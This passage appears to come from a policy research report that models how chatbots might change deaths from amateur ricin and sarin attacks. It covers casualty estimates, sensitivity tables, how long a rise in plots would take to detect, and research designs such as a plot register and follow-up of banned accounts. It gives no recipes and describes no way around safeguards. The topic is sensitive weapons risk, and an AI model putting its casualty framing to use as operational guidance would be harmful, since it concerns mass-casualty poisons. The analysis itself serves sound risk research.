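If attempts double and the success rate rises by a factor of 1.4, chatbots add about 0.02 deaths a year, or one death every 50 years. The last row is 38 times the baseline, but still less than one death every two years. Three-quarters of those deaths would come from mass-casualty attacks, which would happen about once a century.

These numbers are small for the whole world, and they would stay small even if the baseline were ten times too low. The increase in plots would be much easier to notice, because police forces would go from about one recorded ricin plot a year to two, or to more than four if attempts rose fivefold.

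### Sarin

For sarin, counting attackers makes more sense than counting events, because START's 20 sarin events from 1990 to 2020 include several by Aum Shinrikyo and others that involved only talk.

Aum is the only non-state group known to have made sarin and killed people with it in those 31 years, which gives a rate of about 0.03 attackers a year. The high value of 0.1 is the upper limit consistent with 30 years without a documented amateur attempt.

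| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attackers a year who try to make sarin | 0.01 (judgement) | 0.03 (data) | 0.1 (data) |
| Share who use it on people | 1% (judgement) | 10% (judgement) | 50% (judgement) |
| Deaths per successful use | 1 (judgement) | 11 (data) | 300 (analogy) |
| **Expected deaths a year** | **0.0001** | **0.033** | **15** |

For sarin, the highest estimate is 150,000 times the lowest, compared with about 1,700 times for ricin. The range is wider mainly because of the severity values. The middle value of 11 deaths is the average of Matsumoto and Tokyo, two attacks by the same group with the same chemists. The high value represents the several hundred deaths in Ghouta, where an army used military munitions. No statistical method can produce a reliable average for amateurs from these attacks.

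The upper end of the range of death tolls is uncertain even with thousands of cases. Clauset and Woodard used data on 13,274 deadly attacks to estimate the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one on New York on September 11 between 1968 and 2007. Three types of curve fitted the data about equally well, but gave estimates ranging from 11 to 35 per cent. Since the estimates differ threefold with that much data, two attacks can't rule out very much.

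They also found that international attacks had a "heavier tail", with α about 1.93. When α is below 2, the formula gives an infinite average toll, because larger attacks don't become rare fast enough to offset their higher tolls. A real release of sarin can't kill more people than it reaches, so the average is finite, but it depends on where the analyst sets that limit.

Casualty counts that include injuries don't solve the problem. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* finds that attackers used explosives 18 times as often as chemical weapons, yet chemical attacks had the three highest casualty totals. How often a weapon is used is therefore a poor guide to its worst case. But the highest total, for the Tokyo attack, includes 5,500 injured, many of whom went to hospital out of fear and had not been poisoned.

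The success rate is also mostly judgement. Aum succeeded, so the observed rate is one out of one. If Aum were typical, the average would be its 22 deaths divided by 31 years, or 0.7 deaths a year, which is 20 times the middle estimate. A lone person without Aum's money, premises and chemists would probably do much worse, but there have been too few attempts to measure how much worse.

For amateur sarin attempts, we have to add the chatbot's effect instead of multiplying by it. Suppose chatbots lead to one additional attempt every ten years, 2 per cent of such attempts succeed, and each success kills 11 people. That adds 0.1 × 0.02 × 11 = 0.022 deaths a year, about as much as doubling ricin attempts and multiplying their success rate by 1.4. If the 2 per cent figure is roughly right, a few sarin attempts could therefore matter more than many ricin attempts.

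### Which term moves the answer most

The next table changes one ricin term at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Term varied | Range | Deaths a year | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate before chatbots | 1% to 17% | 0.002 to 0.039 | 17 |
| Deaths per ordinary use | 0.1 to 1 | 0.007 to 0.045 | 6 |
| Plots a year | 0.6 to 3.6 | 0.008 to 0.049 | 6 |
| Chatbot's effect on attempts | × 1 to × 5 | 0.011 to 0.057 | 5 |
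| Share of uses that kill ten or more | 0.01% to 1.7% | 0.009 to 0.034 | 4 |
| Chatbot's effect on success | × 0.7 to × 2.6 | 0.008 to 0.030 | 4 |
| Mean deaths in a mass-casualty attack | 10 to 43 | 0.009 to 0.012 | 1.3 |

For ricin, the success rate before chatbots affects the estimate most, but this ranking depends on accepting the analogy with other weapons. The ricin record alone is consistent with up to 26 per cent of delivered attacks killing ten or more people. At 26 per cent, expected deaths would be 0.39 a year, 34 times the middle estimate, and the mass-casualty share would matter most. For sarin, deaths per use matter most under either approach, since they vary by a factor of 300.

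Someone who wants only the percentage change in deaths can ignore the rows for the baseline, because it cancels out of the ratio.

Attempts can rise a lot while deaths barely change. If chatbots multiply attempts by *k* and the original plotters do no better than before, then:

deaths after ÷ deaths before = 1 + (*k* − 1) × (newcomers' success rate ÷ original plotters' success rate)

If attempts rise fivefold but the newcomers succeed only one-fiftieth as often as the original plotters, deaths rise by 4 × 1/50, or 8 per cent. Deaths would also rise far less than attempts if most of the newcomers wanted to post threatening letters and didn't much care whether anyone died.

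Clauset and Woodard's data offer some support for treating the number of attacks and their severity as separate. The yearly number of deadly attacks rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share that killed ten or more people stayed at about 8 per cent. That share could fall if a chatbot led mainly incompetent poisoners to attempt attacks.

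### How little substitution it takes

In the middle case, an average ricin plot causes 5% × 0.27 = 0.0135 deaths. If a chatbot doubles the number of plots and changes nothing else, its net effect is zero when:

share of new plotters who would otherwise have attacked by other means × deaths each would have caused = 0.0135

If each of those other attacks would have killed one person on average, one switcher in 74 new plotters is enough to cancel the additional poison deaths. With more switchers than that, total deaths fall. The break-even share rises to about one in 41 if the chatbot also raises everyone's success rate by 1.4 times, and to about one in ten if it also raises the mass-casualty share to 1.7 per cent.

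Sarin is different because the middle values imply 10% × 11 = 1.1 deaths per attempt. Even if every new sarin attacker had switched from another method, total deaths would fall only if the attacks they gave up would have killed more than 1.1 people on average.

Nobody has measured how many people would switch to poison. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* asks whether the average American mass shooter, a lone man in his mid-30s with no particular expertise or resources, would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if he had the chance. That is the right question, but most of the known switches in Binder's data are from poison to bombs. The break-even figures therefore leave it uncertain whether chatbot recipes for ricin would increase or reduce deaths. They don't show that chatbots save lives, because the new plotters may mostly be people who would otherwise have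 done nothing.

### How long a change would take to show

If chatbots doubled the number of ricin plots, the case counts would take years to show it. The time needed is approximately:

*T* = [(1.645 + 0.84 × √*k*) ÷ (*k* − 1)]² ÷ λ

Here λ is the old yearly rate and *k* is how many times higher the new rate is. The values 1.645 and 0.84 correspond to 5 per cent significance, in a test that looks only for a rise, and 80 per cent power. For a doubling from 0.85 plots a year:

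*T* = (1.645 + 0.84 × 1.41)² ÷ 0.85 ≈ 9.5 years

| What is counted | Yearly rate | Rate doubles | Rate rises by half | Rate rises by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricin plots, from Roul's count | 0.85 | 9.5 years | 34 years | 190 years |
| Ricin plots, from START's two collections | 3.6 | 2.2 years | 8 years | 46 years |
| Successful uses of ricin, middle estimate | 0.04 | 190 years | 670 years | 3,900 years |

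Even if plots had doubled on the day ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, we couldn't expect to detect the change until about 2032. The formula uses a normal approximation, which is rough for such small counts, and an exact calculation gives about ten years. Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate adds a year or two. We could detect a doubling sooner with START's larger counts, but researchers need time to find and check cases, so the latest years in any database are the least complete.

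The calculation also assumes that plots vary only by chance around a steady rate, but terrorism comes in waves. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. If wars, ideologies and imitation make the variance of yearly counts twice the mean, double what chance alone would produce, the 9.5 years become 19.

A rise and fall in chemical attacks could easily be mistaken for the effect of a chatbot. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the yearly number rose to 32 in 2016 and then fell to between three and five by 2020–21. If ChatGPT had come out in 2011, it would have appeared to cause the rise, and if it had come out in 2016, it would have appeared to prevent nearly nine attacks in ten.

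### Better detection can look like more plots

Experts told Righetti that more than ten Americans a year intend to use ricin. If they are right, the public record, at about 0.3 incidents a year, includes about 3 per cent of these people. If police began finding 6 per cent, the count would double even if the number of plotters stayed the same.

Chatbots make this kind of error more likely. More plots will become known if a company reports more users to the police, or if detectives routinely search suspects' chat histories. Journalists may also cover a minor ricin case because it involves AI, when they would once have ignored it. These changes all affect databases built on public sources. Tin and colleagues warn that START's database may give too much weight to countries with established news media. Righetti notes that American state and local police don't have to report every ideological plot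 they stop.

How far the plots got can help distinguish better detection from a real increase in attempts. If only detection has improved, police should find more plots at an early stage, while the number of people poisoned stays the same or falls. If more people are attempting attacks, failed batches, accidental exposures and poisonings should increase too. This check works only if hospitals test for ricin consistently, because more testing would itself uncover more poisonings.

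### What research on gun laws suggests

Few studies have rigorously tested whether measures against terrorism work, so the most useful guidance comes from research on gun laws. Mass shootings are also rare, and their number varies a lot from year to year. Morral (2022), in *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't*, says this makes it hard to detect even fairly strong effects of gun laws on mass shootings.

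The problem persists with much larger numbers. In *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018) simulated laws with a known effect, equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year if the whole country adopted them. Most of the statistical models they tested detected this effect only about 10 per cent of the time. Some also produced false alarms ten times as often as they should have. With so little power, many statistically significant results point in the wrong direction, and all of them greatly exaggerate the effect.

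Ricin plots would have the same problem. At the old rate, we would expect 3.4 plots in four years, and only a count of eight or more would be statistically significant. If chatbots had raised the rate by half, researchers would usually find no significant increase. When they did find one, they would report that plots had multiplied by at least 2.4. The first significant rise reported in ricin plots will probably be an overestimate.

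Schell and his co-authors recommend Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each possibility and update it as cases come in. For example, an analyst might start with a 60 per cent chance that chatbots have no effect on the number of attempts, a 30 per cent chance that they double it and a 10 per cent chance that they multiply it by five. The analyst would then update these probabilities if, say, a complete count found five plots in four years.

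| Effect on attempts | Weight before | Plots expected in 4 years | Chance of exactly five | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3.4 | 12.6% | 65% |
| × 2 | 30% | 6.8 | 13.5% | 35% |
| × 5 | 10% | 17 | 0.05% | under 0.1% |

Five plots would almost rule out a fivefold rise but would provide almost no evidence about a doubling. Reporting the result this way is more useful than reporting "no significant difference", because it shows how large a rise the data can rule out.

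There is no complete count yet of cases since ChatGPT appeared. Roul names three: a suspected plan that German authorities stopped in 2023, a teenager in Saxony in 2025, and the Gujarat plot. Rudakubana's case in Southport is a fourth. The real total is probably higher, because Roul names only about a dozen of his 40 or more cases.

### A register of poison cases

The cheapest way to improve the estimate would be to compile a register of every known poison plot, whether or not the plotter used a chatbot. For each case, researchers would record the motive, the poison, the stage reached, how the police found out and where the plotter got his information. If he used a chatbot, they would also record whether he had decided to attack before he first asked it, and whether it answered, refused or gave him wrong information. The register need not contain any of the instructions.

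A register would show whether the total number of plots is rising, and whether those that began with a chatbot are adding to the others or replacing them. It couldn't prove that a chatbot caused a particular attempt, but the order of events would help in judging whether one did, as it does in the Hyderabad case.

Including all poisons would provide more cases but could hide the effect. Suppose the register gains 50 cases a year, of which only five involve a poison the plotter has to make. If chatbots double those five and don't affect the rest, the total rises by only a tenth, which would take about 13 years to detect. A researcher who counted the five separately could detect the change in less than two years. The people who classify the cases should therefore record whether the poison was home-made or bought, ideally before they know whether a chatbot was involved.

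### Comparisons around a release or a safeguard change

Researchers could also compare the periods before and after a company releases a more capable model or tightens its safeguards. This works badly if they count ricin plots, for the reasons above. It would work better if they counted something companies see every day, such as how many users keep asking about poisons after a refusal, or how many also say they want to hurt someone.

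A worldwide release on a single day gives researchers only one change to study, and anything else that happened that month could explain the result. *Suggestions for Estimating the Effects of State Gun Policies* (Schell, Smart and Morral, 2022) advises treating studies in which only one state changed its law as exploratory. A release staggered across countries would be more informative, because countries still waiting could serve as a comparison.

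Companies also tend to release a new model and new safeguards together. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* warns that separating the effects of combined policies makes the shortage of data worse. Researchers would have a better chance of separating the two effects if a company changed its safeguards a few months before or after it changed the model.

A chatbot company could run an experiment that randomly gives people who ask for help with a poisoning either a plain refusal or a refusal that also mentions a crisis line, then compare how many in each group keep asking for help. Nobody would receive dangerous information. The experiment would measure only the effect on what people ask, so researchers would still have to find out how often asking leads to an attempt.

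### Plots with and without chatbot help

Researchers could use the register to compare how far plotters got with and without a chatbot's help, and so estimate the success ratio in real plots instead of in a laboratory.

For ricin alone, this is hopeless if the outcome measured is use on people, because detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take the 860 cases calculated earlier, or about a thousand years of plots at 0.85 a year. It would be more practical to measure an earlier and more common stage, such as obtaining a weapon. By Righetti's count, terrorists did so in 263 of 581 cases in START's database, or 45 per cent. Detecting a rise to 60 per cent would take about 170 plots in each group. START's main database gains about 17 events a year for all agents combined, so this would take around 20 years.

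The comparison also has two biases. First, people who use chatbots may be younger, less skilled or more isolated than those who don't, so researchers would have to compare plotters from similar dates with similar training and motives. Second, chatbots leave records, and if those records help the police catch plotters early, chatbot users will seem to get less far even if the chatbot gave them good advice. Excluding plots that the police discovered through chat logs would introduce another bias, so researchers should report the results with and without them.

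### Following up banned accounts

Only following up flagged users could measure the conversion rate directly. An independent body with legal authority could match banned accounts with later arrests, convictions and hospital records, then publish only totals. Neither the company nor the researchers would need to see the names. A court or privacy regulator could set the rules in advance, including how long anyone may keep the data.

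If someone appears dangerous, the police must act at once, even though researchers then can't learn whether that person would have tried to attack. Officers could record whether the person had taken a physical step, had only talked, or had been joking, and this would be the best available measure of the outcome.

To estimate uplift as well, the study would need similar people who did not get an answer. It could find them using automatic filters, many of which give each conversation a risk score and block those above a cut-off. Users just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, but only those below it got an answer. A difference in later attempts between the two groups would be fairly good evidence of the chatbot's effect.

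The obstacle is again sample size. If one in a thousand such users made an attempt without an answer and two in a thousand did with one, the study would need about 23,500 people in each group. The "hundreds" of users OpenAI noticed are far too few, so several companies would have to take part for years. A smaller follow-up could still be useful, since finding no attempts among 3,000 flagged users would put the share who make one below about one in a thousand.

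### Trials with harmless stand-in tasks

Trials can narrow the estimate of the success multiplier much sooner than case counts can. The most useful trial for ricin and sarin would give beginners harmless chemistry tasks, chosen with safety officials to require general laboratory skills without teaching anyone to make a poison. Some participants would have a current chatbot and the rest only the internet. The trial should have enough participants to detect a success ratio of 1.5 or 2, and should give them enough time to fail and try again.

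The trial should also let participants quit without losing pay, because much of a chatbot's effect could come from keeping people going. Regularly asking participants how likely they think they are to succeed would show whether chatbots make beginners overconfident, which would be indirect evidence of how chatbots affect attempts.

Even if a trial narrowed the range for the success multiplier from 0.7–2.6 to 1.2–1.6, the sarin estimate would remain almost as uncertain, because most of its uncertainty is about deaths per use.
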